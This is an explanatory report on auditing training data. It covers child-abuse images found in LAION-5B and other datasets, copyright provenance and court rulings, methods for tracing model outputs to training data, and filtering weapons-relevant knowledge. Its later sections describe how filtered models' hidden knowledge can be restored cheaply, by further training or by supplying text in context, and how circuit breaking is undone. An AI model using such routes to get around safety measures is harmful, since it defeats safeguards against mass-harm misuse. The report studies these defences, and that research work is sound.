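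Without opening the links, LAION compared hashes of the dataset's images with 16.2 million hashes from the Canadian centre and the Internet Watch Foundation, a British organisation that does similar work. It also compared them with 3,114 hashes from Thiel. The Canadian list matched 1,129 entries, the British list 18 and Thiel's list 1,714. These add up to 2,861, but some entries matched more than one list.

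LAION calls 2,236 a "strict upper bound" on the links that lead to material known to the two organisations. Many of the links are probably dead, so the number that still worked in 2024 may well have been lower. But LAION matched cryptographic hashes, which miss resized or recompressed copies of known images. This limitation seems to matter, because the two organisations' lists account for at most 1,147 of the 2,236 links, so at least 1,089 were found only through Thiel's list. Some of Thiel's hashes were for suspected rather than confirmed images, but exact matching against 16.2 million hashes still missed about half of what LAION decided to remove.

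Someone who downloads the dataset today can't obtain the images behind the dead links, but a model trained in 2022 may have learned from them. 2,236 is not an upper bound on the number of images such a model may have seen. It is close to Thiel's guess, which would be about 2,000 to 5,000 if it refers to the 1,008 validated images.

Even 2,236 links are only one in 2.6 million entries, so a random sample of a million entries would have had a 68% chance of containing none. LAION had filtered the dataset before its first release. It now recommends that anyone who builds a dataset from the web get hash lists from child-protection organisations.

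The new version also leaves out links reported by Human Rights Watch, which had sent LAION 399 links to images that might reveal private information about children. LAION confirmed this for only some of the links but removed all that matched.

### Later findings in other datasets

The Canadian Centre for Child Protection's *Child sexual abuse and exploitation images identified in dataset* reports a similar finding in NudeNet, a set of more than 700,000 images that researchers use to train nudity detectors. Using image matching and manual review, the centre found nearly 680 known or suspected abusive or otherwise harmful images of minors. More than 120 of them show identified or known victims. The centre did not search for material that was new to it.

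That is about one image in 1,000, a far higher rate than in LAION-5B. The comparison is rough because the centre counted a broader range of harmful images. NudeNet's creators had also collected some of the material from pornographic sites. The dataset had been available for download since June 2019, and the centre found more than 250 academic works that cited or used it, or used a classifier trained on it. The site that distributed the dataset has removed the identified images.

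The largest reported numbers come from Amazon's private data. According to Bloomberg's *Amazon Discovered Child Sex Abuse Content in AI Training Data* (2026), Amazon reported hundreds of thousands of suspected items to NCMEC in 2025, which it had found in data collected for its AI models and removed before training. The Star's *Amazon found ‘high volume’ of child sex abuse material* (2026) gives a 2024 total of only 64,195 reports for Amazon and all its subsidiaries, and notes that reports to NCMEC are not always confirmed.

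Amazon filed about 380,000 of these reports in the first half of 2025. Stanford CIS, a university centre on internet law, points out that Amazon's scans had matched hashes of known images of real victims, and Amazon says none of the reported images was AI-generated. But the reporting form had a box for "Generative AI", and at least 78% of the reports with that box ticked came from Amazon. Many people misunderstood Amazon's reports at first, and press coverage treated them as evidence of a flood of AI-generated abuse images.

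Calculating a rate from Amazon's reports requires knowing how much data it scanned. The reports are also of little use for finding the abusers or getting the images taken down. Amazon told Engadget (*Amazon discovered a 'high volume' of CSAM in its AI training data*) that it had warned NCMEC in 2024 that it would lack enough information to make the reports actionable. It has said only that the images came from external sources.

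## Provenance: where a text came from, who owns it and what a model took from it

The provenance of a text can mean four things. Its address is the web page or file it was fetched from. Its rights are the copyright in the text and any licence the owner has granted. Its lineage is the chain of datasets through which the copy reached a training mixture. Its influence is the difference the text made to the finished model.

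Suppose a reader uploads a recent novel to a site for sharing study notes, where a line at the bottom of every page offers the site's content under a free licence. A crawler then archives the page. The archived copy has the study site's address and a free licence, but the rights still belong to the novelist or the publisher because the uploader could not give them away. If the publisher blocks crawlers from its own website, they can still collect this copy.

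If the license notice on a web page wrongly marks a text as free to reuse, a dataset builder who trusts it passes the mistake on. *The Common Pile v0.1* (2025), which describes a corpus of public domain and openly licensed text, calls this "license laundering". A shop's website may make the opposite mistake by putting its own copyright notice under a public domain Victorian novel.

Rights also vary by country. The Common Pile includes books published before 1929, which are in the public domain in the United States. In France, copyright normally lasts 70 years after the author's death, so a 1928 novel by someone who died in 1970 is protected there until the end of 2040.

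### Counting web addresses

The easiest source audit is to count how many documents or tokens come from each web domain. Elazar and colleagues did this for the five of their ten corpora that record web addresses. C4's pages come from so many domains that the most common, nytimes.com, accounts for less than 0.05% of them. Elsewhere they name patents.google.com as C4's most common domain, probably because they were counting tokens instead of pages.

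A share below 0.05% can still matter to the owner. In a corpus of 365 million pages, it could mean up to about 180,000 pages from the *New York Times*, which is suing OpenAI for using its articles.

Other corpora draw more heavily on single domains. In the English part of mC4, google.com accounts for more than 5% of the documents. In LAION's English captions, about 6% of the entries link to cdn.shopify.com, which serves product photographs for many online shops. The address identifies the company that stores a photograph, so a count by domain would make thousands of shops look like one source.

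Elazar and colleagues report that arxiv.org, a site for scientific papers, supplies more than 12% of the documents in RedPajama. That would be over 110 million papers, far more than the site has, so the figure probably refers to tokens. Papers on the site are posted under several different licences, so even a correct count would not show how many a developer may reuse.

An auditor can find piracy by counting domains if they recognise the site. When the *Washington Post* ranked the sites in C4 by tokens in 2023, b-ok.org, a large source of pirated e-books, came 190th. The same method would miss a pirated novel posted on a study site.

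Licence labels are also unreliable. The Data Provenance Initiative, a volunteer group of researchers, audited more than 1,800 text datasets in 2023, mostly for fine-tuning. It found that popular hosting sites omitted the licence for more than 70% of datasets and had error rates above 50%.

In 2024 the same group studied consent to crawling across 14,000 web domains that supply C4 and similar corpora. A site's owner can use a file called robots.txt to ask crawlers to stay away, or forbid crawling in the terms of service. Within a year, new robots.txt rules had fully closed off the sources of more than 5% of C4's tokens. The share was more than 28% among the most important and actively maintained sources. Terms of service restricted crawling for 45% of C4.

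These sites withdrew consent years after the 2019 crawl that Google used to make C4, so their text is still in every copy of the corpus. A robots.txt file also isn't evidence of ownership, because a forum can allow crawlers even though its users own their posts, and an archive can block crawlers from texts in the public domain.

### Books3 and the pirate libraries

The Pile doesn't record web addresses. Its best-known copyright problem is the pirated books in Books3, which it includes in full. *Datasheet for the Pile* (2022) lists 196,640 books totaling 101 gibibytes. They make up 0.09% of The Pile's documents but 12% of its text.

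Elazar and colleagues came across one of these books by looking for the longest document in each corpus. In The Pile, it is the *International Encyclopedia of the Social & Behavioral Sciences*, a commercial reference work with 28 million tokens. It is also the longest document in RedPajama, whose makers had also used Books3. Finding the same unusual document in two corpora can reveal that they share a source, even if nobody documented it.

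Most authors learned about Books3 from journalists. In 2023 Alex Reisner of *The Atlantic* extracted ISBNs, the standard numbers that identify books, from the Books3 text and used them to identify more than 170,000 titles. *The Atlantic* then published a search tool for authors, and in 2025 it published another for Library Genesis, or LibGen, a pirate library with more than 7.5 million books.

A hit in the Books3 search tool means something different from a hit in the LibGen one. Books3 is part of The Pile, so any developer who trained on all of The Pile used every book in Books3. A hit in LibGen only shows that a developer who downloaded the library had access to the book. Anthropic, for example, trained on selected parts of its pirated collections.

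Court records reveal some of the sources of private models' training data. *Kadrey v. Meta Platforms, Inc.* (2025), a decision of the US District Court for the Northern District of California, describes Meta's use of Books3 for its first two Llama models. In October 2022 Meta downloaded LibGen, a library of pirated books, to test whether the books were useful, intending to license them if so. It failed to get licences, and in spring 2023 it decided to train on the pirated copies anyway. In early 2024 it also downloaded Anna's Archive, a compilation of several such libraries.

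### US copyright law in late 2026

In the United States, the main legal question is whether training is fair use, which permits some copying without the owner's consent. Judges weigh the purpose of the copying, the nature of the work, the amount taken and the effect on the market for the original. As of November 5, 2026, no court had settled the question for AI in general, according to The Rio Times' *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training* (2026).

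The first federal appeals court ruling on AI training came on September 29, 2026. The case involved ROSS Intelligence, a start-up that had built a legal search tool to compete with Thomson Reuters' research service, Westlaw. According to National Law Review's *Headnote to Self*, a contractor wrote about 25,000 training memos for ROSS, with questions based on Westlaw's headnotes, which are editors' summaries of points of law. The case concerned 2,243 of these headnotes.

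The court held that this was not fair use. ROSS wanted to replace Westlaw, and it could have worked from the court opinions, which anyone may copy. According to National Law Review's *First Federal Appellate Fair Use Ruling on AI Training*, the court also found harm to a growing market for licensing headnotes as training data. But ROSS's tool could only find passages, not write new ones, and the court distinguished it from generative AI in a footnote.

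Two trial judges in California had ruled on generative AI in June 2025. In the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Fair Use* (2025), Judge William Alsup treated Anthropic's different copies of the same books separately:

| What Anthropic did | Fair use? |
|---|---|
| Trained language models on books | Yes |
| Bought printed books, scanned them and discarded the paper | Yes |
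| Kept a permanent library of more than seven million pirated copies | No |

Andrea Bartz's novel *The Lost Night* was in Books3, in LibGen, in another pirate library and among the scanned books. These copies presumably have almost identical text, so finding a sentence from the novel in a training corpus can't show which copy the sentence came from. Alsup also noted that Anthropic may have copied parts of the authors' books from reviews, academic papers and blog posts. Only a record of how each file was acquired can distinguish a lawful copy from a pirated one.

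Two days later, Judge Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta in the *Kadrey* case, but wrote that training on copyrighted works without permission would be illegal in many circumstances. The thirteen authors lost because they presented no evidence that Llama would flood the market with competing books. Alsup had dismissed this kind of harm, comparing it to the competition created by teaching schoolchildren to write well. Chhabria rejected the analogy because one person can use a model to produce countless books.

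The rulings also disagree about licensing. Chhabria held that authors have no right to the market for licensing their books as training data, while the appeals court counted the loss of such a market against ROSS. Neither the appeals court nor the two Californian judges can bind the others, so the disagreement may last until a higher court resolves it.

Anthropic avoided a trial over its pirated copies by agreeing to pay $1.5 billion, and a judge gave the settlement final approval on July 20, 2026. Associated Press' *Judge Approves a $1.5B Anthropic Settlement Over Books Used to Train Claude* (2026) puts the payment at about $3,000 for each of some 482,000 books. There are far fewer books than the seven million pirated copies because many copies were duplicates and the settlement covers only books with a US copyright registration. It covers conduct up to August 25, 2025, but not the models'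 output. The Straits Times' *US judge approves Anthropic’s $1.9 billion settlement of copyright lawsuit* (the amount in its title is in Singapore dollars) reports that some authors and publishers opted out and are still suing.

The next important ruling will probably come from New York, where a judge is handling about a dozen combined cases against OpenAI and Microsoft. In September, the parties asked for a decision without a trial. *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight* (Hendrix, 2026) reports that the judge has accepted 56 briefs from outside groups. The US government has also intervened, arguing that training on copyrighted text is in itself fair use. Mondaq's *U.S. Government Backs Fair Use For AI Training In OpenAI Copyright Litigation* contrasts this with a 2025 report from the US Copyright Office, which concluded that whether training is fair use depends on the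 facts of each case.

### Tracing an answer to matching text

The chain can also be followed backwards, from something a model wrote to documents in its training data. OLMoTrace does this for the open Olmo models. Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025), in *OLMoTrace*, describe a version that searches all the training data of OLMo-2-32B-Instruct, a total of 3.2 billion documents and 4.6 trillion tokens. It works in five steps:

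1. It finds the longest stretches of the answer that occur word for word in the training data. A stretch may not run past the end of a sentence or line, begin or end inside a word, or be part of a longer match.
2. It keeps the least probable stretches, one for every 20 tokens of the answer. To estimate a stretch's probability, it multiplies together how frequent each of its tokens is in the training data.
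3. It fetches up to ten passages that contain each stretch, choosing at random if there are more.
4. It merges overlapping stretches, and passages from the same document.
5. It ranks the documents by BM25, a standard search score that rewards shared words, especially rare ones. The score compares each document with the user's question and the whole answer.

Trying every possible stretch would make the first step slow, so the software takes each starting point in the answer and looks up all the text from there to the end in a suffix array. That text almost never occurs in the corpus, but the search ends where it would belong in alphabetical order, and the longest match must be next to that place. In the `banana$` example, "anas" would belong between `anana$` and `banana$`. It shares its first three letters with `anana$` and none with `banana$`, so the longest match is "ana". Each starting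 point needs only one lookup, and the lookups can run at the same time.

The second step favours distinctive wording over length. Ten common tokens, each making up 1% of the corpus, have a combined probability of 10⁻²⁰. Three rare tokens, each occurring once in a hundred million, have a combined probability of 10⁻²⁴, so the tool would keep the shorter, less probable stretch. When Liu and colleagues tried keeping the longest stretches instead, the documents were less relevant.

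The first three steps took an average of 4.46 seconds on 98 real conversations, whose answers averaged 458 tokens. The machine had no GPUs but needed 40 terabytes of fast storage. On a relevance scale from 0 to 3, GPT-4o gave the top document an average of 1.82 and the top five an average of 1.50. An expert rated an earlier version somewhat higher than GPT-4o did, and the two mostly agreed on which documents were better.

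In one example, the model wrote that the Space Needle in Seattle "was built for the 1962 World Fair", and the tool found web pages with the same words. In another, the model solved a problem from a mathematics competition, and one line of its calculation appeared in the data from the last stage of training.

### Why a match is not a cause

Liu and colleagues warn against reading the matched documents as causes of the answer, or even as evidence that it is true. The tool searches only after the model has finished writing, and it uses no information about how the model produced the words.

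In one of their examples, the model wrote "I'm going on an adventure" in a story in the style of Tolkien, and the tool displayed a piece of fan fiction about hobbits. The line is well known from the first *Hobbit* film, so the model could have learned it from any number of reviews, scripts and jokes. Removing the fan fiction from the training data would probably have changed nothing. The model might also have put together such an ordinary sentence without having seen it.

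A model can also learn a fact from one document and express it in different words, so its output doesn't match the document it learned from.

If matching text explained a model's output, the model's predictions should follow the counts in its training corpus. Suppose "the front" occurs 1,000 times and "door" comes next 300 times. A model that had memorised the corpus would give "door" a probability of 30%. *Tracing LLM Behavior to the Training Data with Empirical Next-Token Distributions* (Izzo, 2026) compared such counts from The Pile with the predictions of the Pythia models, which were trained on it.

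The predictions matched the counts almost perfectly for 20% of the strings tested but differed widely for many of the others. Izzo deliberately chose strings of varied length and frequency, so 20% isn't an estimate for ordinary text. Random differences between training runs explain some of the gap. In the larger models, however, the predictions from two runs resembled each other more than either resembled the counts, so these models must have been systematically doing something other than repeating frequencies.

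### Estimating influence

The direct way to measure a document's influence is to train the model again without it and compare the two models. This is infeasible for billions of documents, so researchers use a single trained model to estimate the difference.

The estimate relies on the loss, which measures how badly the model predicts a text. For a token the model gave probability *p*, the loss is −log *p*. The gradient of the loss lists, for each parameter, how much the loss would rise if that parameter increased slightly. Training on a document moves the parameters in the opposite direction to the gradient of the loss on that document. If this movement lowers the loss on a particular answer, the document made that answer more likely.

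In symbols, the influence of document *d* on a question and its answer *q* is approximately

influence(*d*, *q*) = ∇L(*q*)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(*d*),

where ∇L is the gradient of the loss and H is the Hessian, which records how sharply the loss over the whole training set curves around the trained model. Giving *d* slightly more weight, ε, would move the best parameters by −ε H⁻¹∇L(*d*), and multiplying this by the gradient for *q* gives the change in loss on the answer. A positive influence means that the loss falls.

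For example, suppose a model has two parameters and its loss curves four times as sharply for the second as for the first, so that H has 1 and 4 on its diagonal. The gradient for the answer is (2, 1). A document with gradient (3, −1) has an influence of 2 × 3 ÷ 1 + 1 × (−1) ÷ 4 = 5.75, so it made the answer more likely. One with gradient (−1, 2) has an influence of −2 + 0.5 = −1.5, so it made the answer less likely. The second parameter counts for less because the rest of the training data constrains it more tightly.

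The Hessian has an entry for every pair of parameters, and a real model has billions of parameters, so all practical methods approximate the Hessian or leave it out. They also assume that the change is small and that training had reached a minimum, which is only roughly true of language models.

### A benchmark with known sources

These approximations are hard to check, because nobody knows which documents in a normal training corpus a model's output came from. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, got around this by teaching a model facts they had invented, so that only their own documents could be the source.

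In one task, the documents describe made-up functions that always return the same value. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote these documents in seven genres, such as a tutorial or a cheat sheet. In the other task, made-up rules send objects to one of two queues based on a single property. The test questions use wording that the documents avoid. For some models, the researchers added distractors, which copy the wording of the questions but concern other functions.

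Each method then ranked all the documents by their estimated influence on a correct answer. If *N* documents taught the fact, recall is the share of them that appear in the top *N*.

Most of the influence methods did badly. TRAK, one of the better ones, had a recall of about 0.9 when each fact came from one document, but below 0.1 when it came from 50. Distractors reduced it to almost zero. EK-FAC, which approximates the Hessian more carefully, fell from 0.70 to 0.45 as the number of documents rose from 1 to 50. On the queue rules, no influence method exceeded 0.32. BM25 did well throughout, even though it only compares words and doesn't use the model, because each function or rule has its own distinctive words.

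Yu and colleagues trace the failures to two causes. First, only a few tokens in a document teach the fact, but the usual methods average over every token. Second, the usual loss gives little weight to the tokens that the model has learned best. Its gradient includes a factor of 1 − *p*, where *p* is the probability the model assigns to the correct token, so a token predicted with 99% probability contributes only 1% of what it would without that factor.

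They therefore replaced the loss with −log(*p* ÷ (1 − *p*)), called the negative log-odds, whose gradient lacks this factor. They also scored each document by its ten highest-scoring tokens. These are the recalls for the simplest method, which compares gradients without a Hessian, on functions with distractors and 50 documents per fact:

| | All tokens | Top ten tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Usual loss | 0.01 | 0.30 |
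| Negative log-odds | 0.35 | 1.00 |

Averaged over all settings, the two changes together raised recall by 35 to 72 percentage points for the six methods to which both applied.

A second experiment tested causes more directly by removing the documents that each method ranked highest and retraining the model, using an existing benchmark of real facts. When the most documents were removed, changing the loss increased the drop in factual accuracy from 8% to 40% for TRAK, and making both changes increased it from 30% to 46% for EK-FAC. Selecting the top tokens made little difference here, so changing the loss seems to be the more general improvement.

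These experiments are still far from a full pretraining run. Yu and colleagues fine-tuned an already trained model with four billion parameters, adjusting only 130 million added parameters. The main experiments used at most 5,000 short documents, while OLMoTrace searches more than 600,000 times as many. Every answer was a single token. In real pretraining data, a fact may be spread over thousands of pages that each contribute a little, and an auditor has no known answers to help choose the number of top tokens.

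Some evidence comes from a small pretraining experiment discussed in *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026), in which researchers used EK-FAC to look for the sources of toxic output in a model trained on a billion tokens. Removing the highest-scoring 10% of documents reduced toxicity by at most 10%. Removing half of them reduced it by 33% but made the model noticeably worse at predicting ordinary text. When the researchers instead penalised about 2% of individual tokens during training, toxicity fell to between a quarter and a tenth of its earlier level, with little damage. As in the benchmark, scores for whole documents had obscured the few tokens that mattered.

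Better estimates of a text's influence on a model might one day help to divide licence payments among authors. Yu and colleagues mention copyright as a possible use but urge caution with current methods. Such estimates would not settle who may train on which texts because, as Matlin and colleagues point out, measuring a text's contribution does not give permission to use it. A lack of influence is not a defence either, since Alsup's order held Anthropic's pirated library unlawful even for books that the company never used in training.

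## Weapons-relevant text: telling hazard from ordinary science

Text that could help someone build a weapon has no identifier like the ISBN of a pirated book or the hash of a known abuse image. Most text on the relevant subjects is legal, published and useful, so auditors have to decide how to tell hazard from ordinary science before they can count the hazardous text.

### Hazardous, dual-use and proxy knowledge

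Hazardous knowledge is information that would substantially help someone trying to cause mass harm, for example with a biological weapon or a cyberattack. Dual-use knowledge, which has both peaceful and harmful uses, is a much larger category and includes a lot of what people in medicine, chemistry and computer security need for their jobs. Research on how infections spread helps officials plan a vaccination campaign, but it might also interest someone who wants to start an outbreak.

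Hazardous text is hard to separate from ordinary science because both draw on the same expertise. A model able to reason like a doctoral chemist will also understand explosives, according to CTC Sentinel (2026), a journal on terrorism published at the US military academy West Point. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) describes scientists using the company's models to organise data and speed up bioinformatics, and warns that malicious actors could misuse the same capabilities.

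A classifier for toxic text can look for signs that a page promotes harm instead of just discussing it. This doesn't work for science, because a paper with a dangerous detail usually has the same tone, vocabulary and purpose as one without.

Researchers also can't openly share hazardous documents to train a classifier on, so they use proxy knowledge, which is close to what a weapon would require but fairly harmless in itself. The usual source is the WMDP benchmark. Its biology part has 1,273 multiple-choice questions written by experts and comes with 24,453 papers on the proxy topics and 66,360 on general biology.

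All of these papers come from PubMed, a public database of biomedical research, so even the examples of what to remove are published science. A classifier trained on them learns which legitimate biology one group of experts would remove.

### A word list and a classifier

In *Deep Ignorance*, a study of filtering, O'Brien and colleagues from the non-profit EleutherAI and the UK AI Security Institute used these papers to search their corpus of 410 million English documents. The published figures also make the study one of the most detailed public audits of weapons-relevant science.

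The first stage flags any document that contains two or more terms from a list of 6,178. A language model, Llama 3.3 70B, extracted technical terms from 15,231 of the proxy papers, then checked whether each term on its own was relevant to biological risk. A term stayed on the list if at least 40% of its occurrences in the labelled papers were in proxy papers, so some listed terms may be more common in general biology.

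The second stage is a classifier, a version of the small language model ModernBERT that the researchers fine-tuned on 198,184 labelled documents. It checks only the documents that the list flagged. It splits long documents into chunks and rejects the whole document if any chunk scores high enough.

The filter added 0.83% to the computation for training. Scanning the documents with the classifier accounted for only about 0.25 percentage points of this. The step that used the most computation was having a language model rewrite the labelled papers in other styles to give the classifier more varied examples.

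### What the recall figure covers

O'Brien and colleagues tested the word list on two sets of labelled documents:

| Test set | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Papers and rewritten papers | 98.0% | 58.3% |
| The same, plus web documents labelled by Llama | 98.2% | 44.0% |

They conclude that the filter probably catches the vast majority of proxy documents. This seems right for scientific papers, but the test provides very little evidence about the rest of the web. The web documents in the second set came from those that the list had already flagged, so adding them could only raise the measured recall.

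The classifier has a similar limitation. About 90% of its positive training examples are scientific papers or rewrites of them as articles, lectures and exams. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that it may not generalise well to other kinds of text. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) describes the difficulty of getting good labels at scale as a critical problem for filtering, and uses this classifier as an example.

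Precision on web text is easier to estimate, because Llama labelled about 75,000 flagged web documents for the study and classified only 11% as containing proxy knowledge. Precision on the test sets is much higher, at 44% to 58%, because proxy documents make up over a third of each set, a far larger share than on the web.

The list flagged 8.42% of the corpus. If 11% of the flagged documents are real hits, those hits make up about 1% of the corpus, or 3.9 million documents. The 375 million unflagged documents could contain more. If one in a thousand of them expresses proxy knowledge in words that aren't on the list, the list's recall is about 91%, but it falls to 51% if one in a hundred does.

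An auditor could narrow this range by carefully labelling 10,000 random unflagged documents. If none had proxy knowledge, the rule of three would put the rate below 0.03%, and recall would be at least 97%.

### No single prevalence

The share of documents removed depends on whether the classifier reviews the list's flags and on the score it requires:

| Rule for removal | Main corpus | Final-stage data |
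|---|---|---|
| Two or more listed terms | 8.42% | 9.36% |
| Listed terms and a classifier score above 0.0105 | – | 4.96% |
| Listed terms and a classifier score above 0.5 | 0.94% | 2.02% |

For the main corpus, the strictest rule removes about 34.5 million documents and the mildest 3.9 million. These figures don't measure how common hazardous biology is. At the threshold of 0.0105, the classifier can flag a document that it gives only a 1% chance of being a proxy document. O'Brien and colleagues settled on this threshold when it removed about 5% of the final-stage data, so the 5% partly reflects how much data they were willing to lose.

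The 0.94% figure is close to the 1% estimated from Llama's labels, but the classifier learned from some of those labels, so the agreement isn't independent confirmation. Both figures concern proxy knowledge, so the share of documents that would give substantial help with a weapon is presumably much smaller.

As a precaution, O'Brien and colleagues did not publish the documents they removed. Releasing the text that a hazard audit flags would help attackers find dangerous material, but withholding it prevents outsiders from checking the labels.

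### What removal did to the models

O'Brien and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens, with and without filtering. They first had to fix the WMDP biology test, because choosing the longest answer gets 46% of the original questions right. Three other language models each got at least half the questions right when shown only the answer options. The researchers removed the 405 questions that all three got right this way, which left 868.

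They also made a cloze version, which presents the four options to the model separately. Software then picks the option to which the model assigns the highest probability. Random guessing gives 25% on both versions.

| Filter in main corpus / final stage | Multiple choice | Cloze | Average of four general tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.0% | 36.3% | 56.1% |
| List only / list only | 35.4% | 24.4% | 55.5% |
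| List only / list and classifier | 34.0% | 26.8% | 57.9% |
| List and classifier / list and classifier | 35.3% | 25.7% | 57.4% |

Filtering lowered the cloze scores to about chance. On multiple-choice questions, the filtered models kept roughly half of the unfiltered model's advantage over guessing, perhaps because they could still use clues in the answer options. The general scores barely fell with the strictest filter and rose with the other two. Nearly all of the largest rise comes from a single test, in which the model predicts the last word of a passage, so that rise is weak evidence that filtering improves a model.

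Each row is one trained model, so differences of a point or two between the filters probably mean little. Having the classifier review the flags seems to have reduced safety little, if at all. The comparison leaves out the mildest filter, so we can't tell from it whether removing only 0.94% of the corpus would have been enough.

A further experiment suggests that the scores measure more than knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues added documents with deliberately false biology to the training data, hoping to mislead the model, but this often raised the proxy scores of filtered models. False documents shouldn't teach correct facts, so the researchers suspect that the biological vocabulary made the models better at guessing.

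### How long the ignorance lasts

Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can train it further. To simulate an attacker, O'Brien and colleagues trained their models on the proxy papers for up to 10,000 steps, or 305 million tokens. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much of this training as models protected by the best post-training methods. One of these methods, circuit breaking, disrupts a model's internal processing of harmful text. Further training on just Wikipedia articles quickly undid circuit breaking, but didn't raise the filtered models' scores.

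O'Brien and colleagues admit that 10,000 steps is not many in absolute terms. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) estimate that reversing the filter would cost less than $100 for an attacker who already had suitable data and knew how to train a model.

Getting the data may be the greater obstacle for an attacker. O'Brien and colleagues note that WMDP cost over $200,000 to make, and they expect a truly hazardous dataset to be harder to assemble than a proxy one. But that price includes expert-written test questions, which an attacker wouldn't need.

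An attacker can also avoid training by giving the model the relevant text. O'Brien and colleagues made 1,000 questions from the abstracts of proxy papers, and the filtered models did well when they could read the relevant abstract before answering. Circuit breaking prevented this, but no combination of defences withstood an attack that combined further training with supplied text. They point out that someone who can find the right text may not need the model much. This seems less reassuring if the model is capable enough to explain the text and help apply it.

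Kyle O'Brien has since written that filtering alone is not enough for open-weight models. He also wrote that companies may be treating it as a robust solution, and he expects aggressive filtering to stop working as models improve.

Later experiments broadly support both the benefits and the limits of filtering. In Rathi and Radford's medical experiment, filtering individual tokens made the largest model (1.8 billion parameters) predict medical text about as badly as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the computation. When they filtered whole documents instead, the equivalent fraction was 1/30. The effect grew with model size. *DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) alternated normal training on a filtered corpus with steps that made the model worse at medical text. A one-billion-parameter model trained this way needed over 20 times as much further training to match an unfiltered model on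 medical papers as a model trained with filtering alone.

The least encouraging results come from biology models trained on protein sequences instead of text. Developers have excluded many viral sequences from the training data for some of these models, but *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (2025) warns that the models may still encode the excluded knowledge in a form nobody has tested for.

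Maiwald and colleagues trained protein models of up to three billion parameters with and without viral proteins. Proteins are much easier to label than text because database entries record which organism each one comes from. Filtering made the models worse on viral proteins and hardly affected them on others, and the gap grew with model size. But in the largest model, one family of viruses accounted for more than three quarters of the decline in predicting viral sequences, and its performance on some other families hardly changed on a test of predicting the effects of mutations.

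Further training on the removed sequences restored almost all of the lost performance. For the largest model, this cost about $47 to $79 in computing time. Even a filter with nearly perfect labels may therefore offer little protection if an attacker can easily get the excluded data.

### What developers report

In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) describe Anthropic's experiments in removing information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They compared six ways of detecting it, from matching a list of names to asking Claude 3.5 Sonnet to judge each document.

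The researchers had no labelled documents, so they made some by having a model answer harmful and harmless science questions. Claude 3.5 Sonnet classified these with an F1 score, which combines precision and recall, of 0.96. A much smaller fine-tuned model scored 0.94 and was small enough to run on the whole corpus. They then used both in sequence to filter real training data, but the model trained on the filtered data scored slightly higher on harmful questions. They attribute this to differences between real documents and the artificial ones used in the test. This is a good reason not to assume that a hazard detector that is accurate on artificial examples will be accurate on real documents.

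The small classifier worked better alone. At the chosen threshold, accuracy on WMDP fell from 33.7% to 30.8%, with no significant drop on tests of harmless abilities. Chen and colleagues call this a 33% reduction because the model lost 2.9 of the 8.7 points it had scored above the 25% expected by chance. They did not test whether further training would restore the knowledge.

Other developers disclose less. OpenAI wrote in the model card for an open-weight model that it had filtered the pretraining data for harmful content, and for hazardous biosecurity knowledge in particular (quoted in Fortune, 2025). Stella Biderman, one of the *Deep Ignorance* researchers, told Fortune that leading companies are "incredibly secretive" about their data. According to O'Brien and colleagues, several developers mention such filtering, but none gives precise details of what was removed, how much, or how well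 the filter worked. The *Beam Model Technical Report* leaves tailored detectors for individual harms to future work.

A more informative disclosure came in October 2026, when the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced its open-weight model Kimi K3.1 Pro. Maier (2026) explains in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that the model's ability to exploit software flaws had risen steadily during development, although nobody had set out to train it for hacking. Moonshot traced the increase to security material in the general data used for mid-training, a stage after the first pretraining, and in the tasks used for reinforcement learning, in which a model is rewarded for success. It removed this material from both and kept general coding tasks.

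Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, gives these results from the company's test of exploiting real software flaws:

| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the previous model | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro without the cuts | 90.5% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro as released | 81% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% |

The cuts doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%, but reversed only about a sixth of the improvement since Kimi K3. As Maier observes, 81% is still a high score for a model that anyone can download.

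The comparison also can't show how much a pretraining filter would achieve. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as a further-trained version of Kimi K3, so it had already gone through K3's original pretraining. The comparison can't separate the effect of removing documents from that of removing practice tasks either.

Hacking skills may be harder to filter out than biology knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that their method works because precise scientific facts come from a small subset of documents. Finding and exploiting a software flaw depends more on general programming skill, which a model can learn from harmless code.

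### The cost to scientists and defenders

Most documents that a broad filter removes are probably harmless. If only 11% of the documents flagged by the *Deep Ignorance* list contain proxy knowledge, then about 30 million of the removed documents do not, and many of those are presumably ordinary biology and medicine.

The general test scores suggest that this does little damage, but they don't measure the effect on the people most likely to be affected. O'Brien and colleagues used high-school and college questions to check that useful biology survived. They excluded virology and medical genetics because those subjects overlap too much with the proxy topics, so the loss to a virologist, for example, is unmeasured. Chen and colleagues did test related science, and found that chemistry and biology suffered most when they filtered too aggressively.

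Rathi and Radford's medical experiment suggests what an overly broad filter would do. Their filtered models scored at about chance on two medical exams, and with token filtering, answers to ordinary health questions were about a tenth as likely to be correct. This was the intended result because medicine was a stand-in for dangerous knowledge, but losing that much medical knowledge to a real filter would be a serious loss.

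Security researchers have a similar objection to removing material on hacking, because defenders need to find flaws before attackers do. In The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*, Moonshot argues that open models help more organisations inspect their own software, including old systems that get little attention. It therefore aimed to avoid releasing an open model more capable at hacking than any existing one, rather than to remove the ability completely. On that view, a score of 81% isn't necessarily a failure.

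*Position* (2026), a paper on how alignment methods could serve censors, adds a political objection, arguing that the same filters can suppress information a government or company dislikes. If the filtered data is public, other developers can unknowingly train models with the same omissions.

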